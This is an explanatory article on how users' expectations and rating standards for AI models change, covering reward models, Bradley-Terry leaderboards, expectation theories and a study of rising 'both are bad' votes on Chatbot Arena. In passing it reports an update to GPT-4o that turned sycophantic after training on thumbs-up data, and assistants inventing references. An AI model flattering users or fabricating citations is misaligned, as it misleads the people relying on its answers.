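# How AI models change users' expectations and rating standards

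## What does it mean for a rating standard to drift?

People who use AI models often rate the answers, for example by pressing thumbs-up or thumbs-down, giving a score out of five, or picking the better of two. Developers use these ratings to compare versions of a model and to train new ones, and public leaderboards use them to rank models from different companies. The models here are mainly large language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT.

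A rating standard is how good a person thinks an answer must be and which features they consider when judging it. The standard drifts when the same people would judge the same answer differently at a later time. For example, someone who has used an assistant every day for a year might reject an answer that would have pleased them in the first week. Hardly anyone rates the same answer twice in ordinary use, so researchers usually have to infer drift from ratings of different answers, and those ratings can change for several other reasons.

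### How people rate answers

When raters give a thumbs up or down or a score, they make an absolute verdict, judging one answer against a standard they have in mind. A choice between two answers seen together is a relative verdict. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert's textbook on training models with human ratings, describes relative verdicts as the usual training data, with scores often serving as extra information. Some forms also ask how much better the preferred answer is, on a scale of five or eight points, though developers commonly reduce the reply to a win or loss. A win means only that the rater judged one answer better than the other, and both may be wrong.

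Much of the public data comes from Chatbot Arena, a free website now called Arena. A visitor types a question and receives answers from two unnamed models. The visitor can vote for either answer, or press "tie" or "both are bad", and sees the models' names only after choosing. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) explain in *Chatbot Arena* that they chose comparisons over scores because it is difficult to set a consistent grading rubric across many people.

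"Both are bad" is an exception to that design because it is an absolute verdict on both answers. The company behind the site, then named LMArena, let voters decide what it meant, and they might find that both responses "aren't up to your standards".

### From ratings to reward models and leaderboards

Preference data are recorded human judgments of model answers. Training needs far more judgments than people can supply, so developers use the preference data to train a second model, called a reward model, to predict human ratings. It takes a question and an answer and returns one number. The developer then has the assistant write answers, scores them with the reward model, and adjusts the assistant so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

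The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952, turns choices into numbers. It gives each competitor a strength, and the gap between two strengths sets the chance that one beats the other. On a leaderboard the competitors are AI models. In reward-model training they are individual answers. If A has strength *a* and B has strength *b*, then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(*b* − *a*))

Equal strengths give A an even chance. A lead of 1 raises that to about 73%, and a lead of 2 to about 88%. To train a reward model, the developer adjusts its numbers until the formula assigns high probabilities to the choices raters made. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this as logistic regression (a standard statistical method) on differences in reward.

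The formula uses only the gap between the two strengths, so adding ten to both leaves the predicted vote unchanged. The scale therefore has no natural zero, and somebody has to choose one. Chatbot Arena fixed the model Mixtral 8x7B at 1,114 points. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) fixes it at 0, and the choice doesn't affect the ranking. For the same reason, *From Approximation to Emergence* warns against reading a reward model's raw score as an absolute measure of quality.

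Arena's *FAQ* confirms that the site still uses Bradley-Terry ratings and that only votes cast while the models are anonymous count towards the official rankings. The votes can also be used in training, because Arena may share conversations with the companies whose models it tests, after removing details that identify the user.

Training also uses absolute verdicts. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that used thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as an additional reward signal. The company also looks at these ratings when it tests a candidate model on a small number of users. *UXBench* (2026) presents a reward model trained on 8,547 positive and 8,559 negative reactions from real users. Another method, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, trains models directly on single positive or negative labels, without needing pairs.

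### A small model of a verdict

*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) describes a rater's verdict using two quantities. One is the answer's quality as the rater perceives it, and the other is the acceptance threshold, the quality an answer must reach for the rater to accept it. A rater who sees two answers rejects both if even the better one falls below the threshold. Splitting perceived quality into features lets this description account for taste as well.

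Suppose a rater scores an answer on correctness, detail and warmth, and gives each feature a weight. The weights are the rater's taste, and they add up to one. Perceived quality is the weighted sum:

Quality = (weight on correctness × correctness) + (weight on detail × detail) + (weight on warmth × warmth)

The rater accepts the answer if its quality is at least as high as the threshold. Given two answers, the rater chooses the one with the higher quality, and the threshold plays no part in that choice. (A score out of five works like a thumb, except that it needs four thresholds.)

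A rater can change in three ways while the answers stay the same.

- The threshold can rise. Some acceptances become rejections, and no rejection becomes an acceptance. Choices between two answers stay as they were.
- Scrutiny can sharpen. A rater who starts checking references may discover that an answer cites a book that does not exist, and will mark it down for correctness although its text is the same as before. If both answers have flaws of similar size, the choice between them survives. If only one does, it may lose.
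- The weights can shift. A rater who comes to care more about detail will think better of detailed answers and worse of brief ones. Choices can reverse, and absolute verdicts can move in both directions.

Chen and colleagues call a rater "pickier" when the rater has become harder to satisfy, either because their threshold has risen or because they scrutinize answers more closely. A change of taste is different because it makes the rater harder to please with some answers and easier with others.

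If every rater's threshold rose tomorrow, the share of thumbs-up ratings would fall, and a developer might conclude that the product had got worse. A leaderboard built only on choices between two answers would not register the change. Oakland University's *Reward Model Training Demo* shows the same limit in training. It builds a toy reward model as a weighted sum of an answer's features and fits it to pairs of answers. The training produces a set of weights that estimate taste, but no threshold, because comparisons contain no information about one.

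### Example: one rater at two dates

A tenant asks an assistant to explain a clause in a lease, saves two answers, and rates them in January and again in June. All the numbers are invented. Answer A scores 8 out of 10 for correctness, 4 for detail and 5 for warmth. Answer B scores 6, 8 and 6. In January the tenant's weights are 0.6 for correctness, 0.2 for detail and 0.2 for warmth, and the threshold is 6.

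Answer A then has a quality of 4.8 + 0.8 + 1.0 = 6.6, and answer B has 3.6 + 1.6 + 1.2 = 6.4. The tenant accepts both and slightly prefers A. The table shows this alongside four versions of June.

| | Quality of A | Quality of B | Threshold | Verdict on A | Verdict on B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 6.6 | 6.4 | 6 | accept | accept | A |
| June: higher threshold | 6.6 | 6.4 | 7 | reject | reject | A |
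| June: tenant notices errors in both | 5.4 | 5.2 | 6 | reject | reject | A |
| June: tenant notices an error in A only | 5.4 | 6.4 | 6 | reject | accept | B |
| June: more weight on detail | 5.8 | 6.8 | 6 | reject | accept | B |

With the higher threshold, two acceptances become rejections, but the tenant still prefers A. In the rows about errors, each error lowers the answer's correctness score by two points. In the last row, the tenant's weights change to 0.4 for correctness, 0.4 for detail and 0.2 for warmth. The tenant now prefers B, which clears the threshold by a wider margin than it did in January.

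A researcher cannot always identify the cause from the verdicts alone. A higher threshold produces the same three verdicts as errors in both answers, and a new taste for detail produces the same verdicts as an error in A. To separate these cases, the researcher needs more than one pair of answers. A taste for detail should help detailed answers in general, whether or not they contain mistakes. Chen and colleagues suggest using answers with known flaws, which would show whether raters had become better at finding flaws.

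Arena's four buttons complicate this because one of them is "both are bad". In January the tenant would vote for A. In June, with the higher threshold, the same tenant would press "both are bad", and Arena would not record the preference for A. As Chen and colleagues point out, a higher threshold therefore changes which comparisons end in a win. The stronger model's share of the remaining wins could change even if nobody's preferences had.

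The effect of "both are bad" votes on ratings also depends on how the analyst treats them. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) leaves them out before fitting the Bradley-Terry model. Chen and colleagues count each one as half a win for each model, so a rise in these votes would pull the two models' ratings closer together.

A weighted sum simplifies real preferences. Lambert notes in *Lecture 8* that preferences depend on context and framing, and that on complex questions they can be circular, with a person preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. No fixed set of weights can reproduce circular preferences. The model is still useful for distinguishing the different kinds of change.

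### Other reasons for a score to change

Ratings may fall for reasons other than a change in standards, most obviously because the model changed. Companies often update the model behind a product name, so people who rate an assistant in March and June may be rating two different systems. Researchers can avoid this by using a frozen version of the model, such as a dated snapshot or fixed published weights. Even then, the company that runs it can change its standing instructions or limit the length of its answers.

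Users' questions can also become harder as people learn what an assistant can do, so an unchanged model fails more often. LMArena reports that about 70% of Arena's prompts each month are new. A change in the mix of tasks can have a similar effect even if no task becomes harder. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), an account of a chatbot in public use, reports that the balance of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings varied significantly between activities such as romantic role-play and image generation. The overall score would therefore change if users moved from one activity to the other.

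A change in the mix of raters can also make the average rating harsher, even if each person stays as lenient as before. Early users of a product may be enthusiasts, while later ones may be sceptical or use it only because an employer told them to. Checking this requires following the same people over time, and the records do not always allow it. The Arena data behind *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* include the time of each vote but not the identity of the voter, and one person may have voted many times.

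Finally, the interface can change. A new button or layout may alter which users respond and when. According to Lambert's textbook, users may think a model less intelligent if it replies too fast. A platform also decides which answers appear together. LMArena shows new models and top-voted models more often, so an old model may meet stronger opponents each month and its raw win rate may fall. Bradley-Terry ratings account for opponent strength.

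Collecting more ratings does not remove any of these problems. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) explains that the usual method treats each rating as a noisy sample of one stable preference. More ratings reduce random errors but not a shift that many raters share, so a very large dataset only estimates the shifted preference more precisely. Researchers instead have to hold the other causes constant. Blind votes on unchanged models help with this, as do anchor responses, which are saved answers that people rate again at intervals.

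### Did exposure to models move the standard?

If a researcher rules out all of these causes and the same people still judge the same answers differently, the researcher has shown that their standard drifted, but not that using AI models caused the drift.

Each kind of change in the rater could come from exposure or from something else. The tenant's threshold might rise after months of reading better answers, or because a dispute with the landlord has made mistakes more serious. The tenant might scrutinize answers more closely after catching the assistant inventing references, or after a friend who is a lawyer explains what to look for. The tenant might come to prefer shorter answers after tiring of long ones, or because of reading on a phone. News coverage, advertising and practice at the rating task could also contribute.

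Timing is weak evidence that better models raised a rating standard. Models have improved year by year, but many other things changed over the same years, and any of them might have raised it. A stronger test compares people whose exposure to models differed for reasons unrelated to their standards, for example because an experimenter gave some of them a better model, and asks everyone to rate the same saved answers. Ordinary preference data rarely permit even a rough version of this comparison. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that timestamps are often available, rater identities are less reliably available, and records of what each rater had seen before are usually missing.

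## How do expectations shape satisfaction with an AI assistant?

People judge an AI assistant partly by comparing it with what they expected. An answer that pleases one user can disappoint another who expected more, and expectations change as people read advertisements, talk to friends and try other models. Marketing researchers and psychologists studied these comparisons for decades before chatbots became common. More recent experiments apply their theories to AI, usually by giving people the same system but describing it in different ways.

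### Expectation and disconfirmation

In *A Cognitive Model of the Antecedents and Consequences of Satisfaction Decisions*, Oliver (1980) proposed that a consumer's satisfaction depends on what they expected of a product and on whether it turned out better or worse. Researchers call the difference disconfirmation, which is positive when the product beats expectations and negative when it falls short. Oliver tested the idea in a two-stage field study of people who did and did not get a flu shot, and the results supported it.

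A simple version of this theory, known as expectation-disconfirmation, is

Satisfaction = *a* + *b* × expectation + *c* × (performance − expectation)

Performance here means perceived performance. The constant *a* sets the starting level, and *b* and *c* set how much each part counts. Expectation appears twice, so if a person expects one point more and perceives the same performance, satisfaction rises by *b* and falls by *c*, a net change of *b* − *c*.

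High expectations can raise or lower a user's rating of an AI assistant. *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration* (Khadpe, Krishna and colleagues, 2020) describes both effects. In an assimilation effect, people adjust their perceptions to match their expectations, so those who expect more give higher ratings. In a contrast effect, people react to the gap between what they expected and what they got, so those who expect more give lower ratings.

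Suppose two users both perceive an assistant's performance as 6 out of 10, but one expected 5 and the other expected 8. If *a* is 0 and *b* is 1, each rating equals the user's expectation plus *c* times the difference between perceived performance and expectation. When *c* is 0.5, the ratings are 5.5 and 7, each halfway between the user's expectation and 6. When *c* is 1.5, the ratings go past 6, to 6.5 and 5.

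| | Rating from the user who expected 5 | Rating from the user who expected 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Assimilation (*c* = 0.5) | 5.5 | 7 |
| Contrast (*c* = 1.5) | 6.5 | 5 |

If *c* is exactly 1, both users give a 6 and their expectations make no difference.

Newcastle University's *Expectation Confirmation Theory*, a summary of this research, suggests that assimilation is more likely when a technology is complex and its performance is hard to evaluate, because consumers may then rely more on their initial expectations. For an AI assistant, this would mean that advertising raises satisfaction most when users cannot easily check the answer, such as a summary of a long contract they have not read. Advertising would help less when the assistant writes a program that crashes, because the failure is obvious. The summary also reports that bad experiences affect satisfaction more than good ones.

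Bhattacherjee (2001), in *Understanding Information Systems Continuance*, adapted expectation-confirmation theory to explain why people keep using software after trying it. In a survey of online banking users, those who felt the service had met their expectations were more satisfied and found it more useful. Satisfaction and perceived usefulness in turn predicted whether they intended to keep using it. A survey of this kind cannot rule out that satisfied users misremember their expectations as having been met.

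The theory also explains reactions to low expectations poorly. Someone who expects a useless answer and gets one has their expectation confirmed but is unlikely to be satisfied. TheorizeIt's *Expectation confirmation theory* notes that researchers have proposed other standards of comparison for this reason, including desires, ideals, fairness, and past experience with products and brands. Past experience matters particularly with AI because many people have used several assistants.

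### Changing the description of the same system

Several experiments have found assimilation, meaning that ratings move towards expectations. Chu, Karcz and colleagues (2025), in *User Judgment of an AI Model is Biased by its Description*, told some participants that a simulated training system for job interviews used a basic AI model and told others that it used an advanced one. Those told it was advanced agreed more with the system's feedback, rated that feedback more favourably and were more willing to use it. *From Expectation to Evaluation* (Sun, Dillion and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments, with a total sample of 1,260, in which higher expectations also led to more favourable ratings of suggestions of equal quality.

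In *Good for the Planet, Bad for Me?*, Klesel and Messer (2026) offered people a choice between two models, one with five stars for performance and one with three. Both were really GPT-4o mini. When the researchers added an energy label that favoured the three-star model, 68 of 173 participants chose it. They reported lower satisfaction than those who chose the five-star model (a median of 5.33 against 6.00) and lower perceived quality. The two groups sent a similar number of prompts, of similar length. But participants picked their own model, so the groups may have differed in other ways. For example, people who care about energy use might also be more critical of AI.

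Khadpe and colleagues found a contrast effect, in which people rated a chatbot higher when they had expected less of it. They told participants that a travel-booking chatbot was modelled after a toddler, an inexperienced teenager, a shrewd travel executive or a trained professional. Trained customer-support workers actually typed all the replies, without knowing which description the participant had seen. On a five-point scale, participants who had read the toddler or teenager description expected a usability of 2.41, and the others expected 3.10. After booking a trip, the group with lower expectations rated usability higher, at 4.02 against 3.58. They were also more willing to keep using the chatbot, at 4.25 against 3.42.

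Khadpe and colleagues explain this as disappointment among people who expected a competent agent. However, average usability ratings rose after use in both groups, which fits a milder explanation that the high-expectation group was also pleasantly surprised, but less so. In a further study, people were more drawn to try a system described as competent. A company may therefore attract users with a description that later makes them harder to please.

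Expectations can also change without any measurable effect on later ratings. In *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes*, von Felten, Müller and Schöning (2026) asked 28 students to click on targets with an ordinary computer mouse, and falsely told them that AI assisted the mouse in two of the three rounds. On a seven-point scale, expected performance rose from 3.6 without the supposed AI to about 5.6 with it. Speed, accuracy and the students' ratings of their workload stayed the same. Usability ratings did not differ reliably either, although the average was lowest for the version with the most elaborate story, in which a fake sensor supposedly read signals from the hand.

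In interviews, many of those students still described the supposed AI as smoother or faster, and none suspected a trick. A sample of 28 can also miss a modest effect. Von Felten and colleagues suggest that familiarity with a mouse may have kept the ratings stable. That would fit the idea that expectations matter less when performance is easy to judge. The travel chatbot experiment fits this idea too, since participants could see whether the chatbot had found a suitable hotel and flights. But the experiments differ in too many other ways to establish the rule.

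For *Beyond the Hype*, Joy, Ammari and Sheehan (2025) interviewed nine early buyers of AI assistants, including the heavily promoted Rabbit R1 and Humane AI Pin. Marketing had encouraged people to buy, and when the assistants fell short of their expectations, they often became frustrated or stopped using them. These buyers had weeks or months to discover what the assistants could not do, whereas most experiments last less than an hour.

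### Judging against recent experience

Expectations about a particular product are only one possible reference point. In the 1940s the psychologist Harry Helson proposed that people judge anything against an adaptation level, a weighted average of what they are judging now, its surroundings and their past experience. Anything at that level seems neutral. A medium-weight bag, for example, feels heavier after a series of light bags than after a series of heavy ones. Similarly, an answer that seemed good among poor answers might seem ordinary after a month of excellent ones.

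Allen Parducci argued in the 1960s that people judge an experience against the whole set of their recent experiences, not just the average. In his range-frequency theory, a judgment is a weighted average of two values, often with roughly equal weights. The range value is how far an item lies along the range from the worst to the best in the set. The frequency value is the share of the other items that it beats.

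For example, suppose a user reads one of two sets of five answers and rates an answer of quality 5 that appears in both. The other four answers differ, but quality in both sets ranges from 0 to 10 and averages 4.4. Each rating below is the average of the two values, multiplied by ten.

| Quality of the other four answers | Range value | Frequency value | Rating out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 3, 4, 10 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 6.25 |
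| 0, 1, 6, 10 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 5 |

If people compared each answer only with the average, the two ratings would be equal. In Parducci's theory, the same answer is rated more than a point lower in the second set because it is better than only two of the others instead of three. A very good alternative can also lower the rating. If the best answer in the first set had a quality of 20, the range value would fall to 0.25 and the rating to 5, although the rated answer would still be better than three of the other four.

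A user might give a lower rating because the answer now seems worse, or only because they have reserved the top of the scale for something better. Either way, the theory predicts that the order of answers within a set stays the same, because a better answer always scores higher on range and at least as high on frequency. Such context would therefore change how users judge each answer on its own but not how they rank the answers. A rise in the acceptance threshold would have much the same effect.

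The hedonic treadmill extends the idea of a moving reference point to happiness in general. Philip Brickman and Donald Campbell argued in 1971 that people get used to good and bad changes and return to a neutral level of happiness. In a 1978 study, Brickman and two colleagues found that 22 lottery winners were not significantly happier than 22 people from the same neighbourhoods, and that the winners took less pleasure in everyday activities.

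Later research weakened the original claim. In a revision published in 2006, Ed Diener, Richard Lucas and Christie Scollon pointed out that most people's usual level of well-being is above neutral, differs from person to person, and can change permanently. Different parts of well-being can also move in different directions, and some people adapt much more than others. Adaptation is common but not always complete, as long-term studies had found lasting drops in life satisfaction after unemployment and severe disability.

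Ganuthula, Balaraman and Vohra (2025), in *Hedonic Adaptation in the Age of AI*, apply the treadmill to AI. They argue that users quickly come to treat new capabilities as normal, and they write the change in a user's reference point as

New reference point = old reference point + γ × (capability − old reference point)

γ sets how fast the user adapts. Suppose the reference point starts at 4, the assistant's capability is 8, and γ is 0.5 per month, so the reference point closes half the gap each month. Over three months it rises to 6, then 7, then 7.5, and the assistant's lead over it shrinks from 4 points to 0.5. If the user then switches to an assistant with a capability of 10, the lead jumps to 2.5. A month later the reference point reaches 8.75, which is above the old assistant's capability of 8.

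Ganuthula and colleagues' argument is theoretical, and they do not test it on users. They also propose that satisfaction follows a logarithmic curve, so that each doubling of capability adds the same amount of satisfaction. Such a curve produces diminishing returns even for someone whose reference point never moves, so a small rise in satisfaction after a large technical improvement isn't enough to show that users have adapted. The treadmill concerns how people feel about their circumstances, which may change more or less than their rating of a single answer. For instance, users might get used to an assistant's warmth while still rating each friendly reply highly.

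### The landing-page experiment

In 2026, researchers tested how much a model's advertised strength affects people's opinion of it after they use it. They recruited 162 people in the United States through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and gave each person one of six models. These were a strong, a middling and a weak model from each of two families, OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude.

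Each participant first saw a landing page that named a model. The name was accurate for 54 people. Another 54 saw the name of a stronger model than the one they would use (the oversold group), and the remaining 54 saw the name of a weaker one (the undersold group). Everyone then did three tasks with the chatbot: recreating a target picture, writing to a recruiter about a sales job, and turning sets of letters into funny acronyms.

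The researchers measured impressions before and after the session with two questionnaires, one about how useful and easy the chatbot was and one mainly about how intelligent it seemed. Before use, the oversold group rated the chatbot higher than the undersold group did, by 0.43 standard deviations for usefulness and ease and 0.66 for intelligence. Most of the difference in perceived intelligence came from underselling, since the undersold group was 0.53 standard deviations below the group with accurate names, while the oversold group was only 0.12 above it.

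Overall, oversold users rated their model more favourably, and the researchers concluded that the advertised strength still influenced ratings after use. On the acronym task, however, the undersold group was more likely to say the model exceeded expectations. On a scale from 1 (fell short of expectations) to 3 (exceeded them), this group averaged 2.37, against 2.06 for the oversold group and 1.98 for the group with accurate names. The other two tasks showed no significant differences. Model quality may explain part of the undersold group's higher score, because the study could not undersell the weakest model or oversell the strongest, so the undersold group had better models on average.

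The landing page also changed how people used the chatbot. Oversold users gave it more direct orders, while undersold users wrote longer messages and built on its earlier replies more often. These differences were clearest on the acronym task.

GPT-5 scored each submission against a list of criteria. Stronger models produced better work (a standardized coefficient of 0.44), but a model's advertised strength had no significant effect on the scores (0.14).

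The researchers then tested three possible predictors of the change in each person's impressions: output quality, whether the model had met expectations, and how much more confident the person felt about doing the tasks with it. Each coefficient below is the change in impression, in standard deviations, associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in the predictor.

| Predictor | Change in usefulness and ease | Change in perceived intelligence |
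|---|---|---|
| Output quality | −0.01 | 0.11 |
| Expectations met | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| Gain in confidence | 0.47 | 0.36 |

Neither coefficient for output quality differs significantly from zero. The researchers tested each predictor separately, so squaring a predictor's coefficient gives the share of the variation associated with that predictor. This share is about 22% to 25% for expectations met.

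The researchers concluded from this that user ratings, including the preference data behind public leaderboards, measure how well expectations were managed at least as much as they measure the model itself. The experiment is good evidence that a model's name affects people's impressions, but much weaker evidence that expectations matter as much as the model's quality or that the result extends to leaderboards.

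Participants rated both how well the chatbot met their expectations and their impressions of it in the same session, so someone in a good mood, or generous with ratings, could score high on both. The researchers reply that they used different scales at different times, but mood could still affect both ratings. Both ratings also depend on the person's initial opinion, because someone who starts with a low opinion of the chatbot can more easily say that it exceeded expectations, and their opinion has more room to rise.

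Output quality, by contrast, was difficult to measure. Human raters who scored a sample of the work agreed only modestly with one another (average correlation 0.30), and GPT-5's scores agreed with the human average about as well. The correlation was only 0.18 for work done with GPT models. Noisy scores push a coefficient towards zero, so real differences in quality may have affected impressions more than the table shows. The scores were good enough to detect differences between strong and weak models, but predicting how one person's opinion will change is harder.

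Leaderboards pose another problem for the claim, because Arena voters do not see the models' names until they have voted. A voter who cannot tell which model is which has the same expectation of both answers, so the expectation terms in the expectation-disconfirmation formula cancel and the choice depends on perceived performance. The researchers recommend hiding names as a remedy, but they caution that this fails if users can recognize a model from its output.

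General expectations could still affect Arena's "both are bad" votes, which are absolute rather than comparative and have become more common. The researchers' conclusion applies more directly to ratings inside a named product, such as a thumbs-down in ChatGPT. Anyone who compares products by these ratings should expect reputation to affect the scores.

### Praise for one product and better rivals

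High expectations can raise an assistant's ratings, as in most of these experiments, while experience of better models might lower them. Both are possible because the two can affect different parts of a user's judgment. Praise for an assistant can make its answers seem better, especially when they are hard to check. Experience of better models can raise the minimum quality a user will accept, because the user now knows what another product can do.

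Suppose a user perceives an answer's quality as 6.5 and has an acceptance threshold of 6. An enthusiastic review might raise the perceived quality to 7, putting the answer further above the threshold. If the user then spends a month with a better assistant and the threshold rises to 7.5, they would reject the same answer, even though the review still makes it seem better. Praise can also backfire without a competing assistant, as with the travel chatbot, when the user notices the gap between the promise and the result.

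The experiments provide much better evidence for the effect of praising an assistant than for the effect of using a better rival. Researchers changed what people read about a system and measured their reactions, usually within one session. They did not have people use a better assistant long enough to get used to it and then judge the old one again.

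## Have people become harsher judges of models that did not change?

Chen and colleagues analyzed 1,260,967 blind votes on Chatbot Arena and found that, between May 2023 and August 2024, voters became more likely to reject both answers from the same two unchanged models. This is fairly good evidence that voters became harder to satisfy, but much weaker evidence of why, because AI models improved over the same months and many other things changed too.

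An Arena voter can choose one of the two answers or press "tie" or "both are bad". Arena's organizers added the "both are bad" button on 29 April 2023, so the study starts on 1 May. The votes come from a log that the organizers published in August 2024 so that others could reproduce the leaderboard. For each vote, the log lists the two models, the button pressed, the time, some features of the prompt and a scrambled code for the voter's network address, but not the text of the question or the answers.

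### Comparing each pair with itself

Chen and colleagues sorted the 129 models in the log by whether their versions could change. They classed 106 as frozen: 33 dated snapshots, such as gpt-4-0314, and 73 models whose developers had published the weights. They excluded the other 23 because a name like "gemini-pro" can point to different models from month to month. The log contains 2,231 different pairings of the frozen models.

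The overall share of "both are bad" votes would be a poor measure of voters' standards, because Arena keeps adding and retiring models. Suppose voters reject both answers from a weak pair of models 30% of the time in January and 36% in June, and both answers from a strong pair 10% of the time in January and 16% in June. If the weak pair gets 90% of the votes in January and 10% in June, with the rest going to the strong pair, the overall share falls from 28% to 18%, even though voters became harsher on both pairs.

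The study avoids this problem with a regression that gives every pair its own baseline, which statisticians call a fixed effect:

Chance of "both are bad" = the pair's baseline + β × months since May 2023

The baseline accounts for everything constant about the two models, including how good they are. β is the average monthly change within a pair, which is 1.2 points in the example (6 points over five months). Some versions of the regression also include features of the prompt.

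### More rejections, same winners

Of the votes on frozen pairs, 17.1% were "both are bad". The estimate of β is 1.71 percentage points a month, with a standard error of 0.18, so the 95% range runs from about 1.4 to 2.1. The standard error allows for events that affect every vote in a given week, such as a news story or a fault on the site. Without that allowance, it would be 0.07.

Chen and colleagues also made a simpler comparison of the fourteen pairs that had at least fifty votes in each of two periods, May to October 2023 and February to August 2024. Voters rejected both answers more often in the later period for every pair, and the overall share of such votes rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. If each pair's rate had been equally likely to rise or fall, independently of the others, all fourteen would rise by chance about once in 16,000 tries. The pairs share voters and dates, so the true probability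 is higher, but the direction of the change is hard to doubt.

The extra "both are bad" votes replaced votes for a winner. The share of votes that picked one answer fell by 1.62 points a month, while the share of ties fell by only 0.09. Chiang and colleagues, who built Arena, describe both "tie" and "both are bad" as buttons for voters who are unsure. If voters had merely become less sure, ties would probably have risen too.

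When voters picked a winner in 2024, they chose the stronger model about as often in August as in January. The estimated trend was 0.00 points a month, and the 95% range for the change over the whole period was 1.9 points either way. Rejections rose by about 14 points over the same months. In Arena's first months in 2023, when it had few votes and few models, the stronger model's share of wins fell as much as 9.4 points below its May level. From December it stayed 4 to 6 points below that level.

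### The size of the shift

A simple model turns the rise in the fourteen pairs into a change in the acceptance threshold. Suppose the quality of the better answer varies from vote to vote along a normal curve, and voters press "both are bad" whenever it falls below their threshold. To give 15.5% rejections, the threshold must lie 1.015 standard deviations below the average. To give 23.3%, it must lie 0.729 below. The shift is therefore

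−0.729 − (−1.015) ≈ 0.29 standard deviations

If the better answer in a battle was at the 20th percentile of such answers, it would have passed in the earlier period but failed in the later one. The later votes came an average of 5.3 months after the earlier ones, so the threshold rose by about 0.05 standard deviations a month.

The same shift affects pairs differently depending on their strength. It would raise a 5% rejection rate to about 9%, and a 40% rate to about 51%. A smaller rise in percentage points among strong models therefore doesn't necessarily mean a smaller change in standards.

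The votes would look identical if the threshold had stayed the same and voters had instead rated every answer 0.29 standard deviations lower, perhaps because they noticed more mistakes.

### Regular voters and newcomers

To check whether the rise came from a change in who was voting, Chen and colleagues followed 24,508 network addresses that appeared in the log over at least a month. These were 6% of the addresses but accounted for 29% of the votes. Within the same address, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.90 percentage points a month.

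A stricter comparison used only cases where the same address judged the same pair more than a month apart. This left 11,642 votes and gave a less precise estimate of 2.30 points a month (standard error 0.68). The main result also did not depend on the most active 1% of addresses, which cast 22% of all votes. Without their votes, the trend was 1.65 points a month.

Practice on the site may explain part of the rise. In the same month, people who had already voted at least ten times were 2.56 points more likely to reject both answers than people with fewer votes. But when the researchers accounted for the number of earlier votes, the rate of rejecting both answers still rose by 1.50 points a month among the addresses they followed.

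Later newcomers were harsher too. On their first recorded vote, people who arrived a month later were 1.25 points more likely to reject the same pair. By August 2024, the gap between that month's new voters and those from May 2023 had reached 11.6 points. Practice on Arena can't explain this. The newcomers may have used better models elsewhere before they arrived, or Arena may have begun to attract more critical people.

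The weak point in these comparisons is that they identify voters by network address. People at a university or an office can share one address, so what looks like one voter growing stricter may be a different person voting.

### Harder questions, altered models and a new interface

Each row of the table shows the same regression with an added control or on only part of the log, to check for causes other than the voters themselves.

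| Check | Rise in "both are bad" (points a month) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| All votes on frozen pairs | 1.71 | 0.18 |
| **Prompts** | | |
| Controls for language, content and difficulty | 1.63 | 0.15 |
| Easy English prompts with a single turn | 1.30 | 0.17 |
| Prompts that recur often | 1.61 | 0.96 |
| **Models** | | |
| Dated OpenAI and Anthropic snapshots | 1.41 | 0.20 |
| Models with published weights | 2.12 | 0.29 |
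| Models with steady answer length | 1.16 | 0.16 |
| **Interface** | | |
| Within periods between 11 major page changes | 2.61 | 0.48 |
| Within periods between all 56 page changes | 1.03 | 0.31 |

The most serious rival explanation is that users asked harder questions over time. To test this, the researchers controlled for seven tags, such as complexity and domain knowledge, that an AI model had assigned to every prompt using the same criteria. The trend hardly changed, and it also appeared in each of the seven most common languages.

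The tags are coarse, however. Two prompts can both be tagged as complex even if one is much harder, and the log has no text to check this against. Chen and colleagues therefore calculated how strongly unrecorded features of the prompts would have to be related to time to explain the whole trend. Under the usual assumption of their method, the relationship would have to be 36 times as strong as it is for the recorded features. That assumption sets a low limit on how much of the variation in votes a perfect description of the prompts could explain. The recorded features explain about 2% of the variation within pairs. If a perfect description could explain 23%, unrecorded features could explain the whole trend even if they were no more strongly related to time than the recorded ones.

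The rise also appeared for 17 of the 18 most frequently judged models when each model's pairs were taken separately. A fault in one or two models therefore can't explain it, but harder questions could, because they would affect every model.

When a company changes how it runs a frozen model, for example by giving it new standing instructions, the length of the model's answers often changes too, and the log records that length. Of the 40 models the researchers checked, only eight had steady answer lengths. Answers from Claude 3 Opus became about 3% shorter each month and those from Llama 3 70B about 6% longer, though changes in the questions could also explain this. The trend among the eight steady models is lower, at 1.16 points, but voters rejected these models less often to begin with. On the normal curve, their trend is about 0.06 standard deviations a month, compared with 0.07 for all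 frozen pairs.

The researchers used the public history of Arena's code to check whether interface redesigns had caused the rise in "both are bad" votes. If they had, the share of these votes should have jumped when the redesigns went live. The share shifted by an average of 1.6 points, up or down, around the eleven major changes, the same as around comparison dates with no major change. The trend is about 40% smaller when measured only within the periods between all 56 changes, but many of those periods lasted just a few days, which left little time for a trend to appear.

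On 7 August 2024, a week before the log ends, daily votes rose from about 5,800 to 7,500 and the share of "both are bad" votes on frozen pairs jumped by 8.7 points, for reasons that remain unexplained. Standards do not change that much overnight, so an influx of different voters or questions seems more likely. Leaving out the final week lowers the main estimate to 1.56.

### A long trend from short comparisons

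Of the votes on frozen pairs, 92% were cast in 2024. Arena replaced models quickly, and the typical vote was on a pair that stayed in use for only about two months. The rise from 2023 to 2024 is therefore pieced together from many short, overlapping comparisons. Among pairs that lasted at least six months, mostly early open models, the rise was smaller, at 1.10 points a month.

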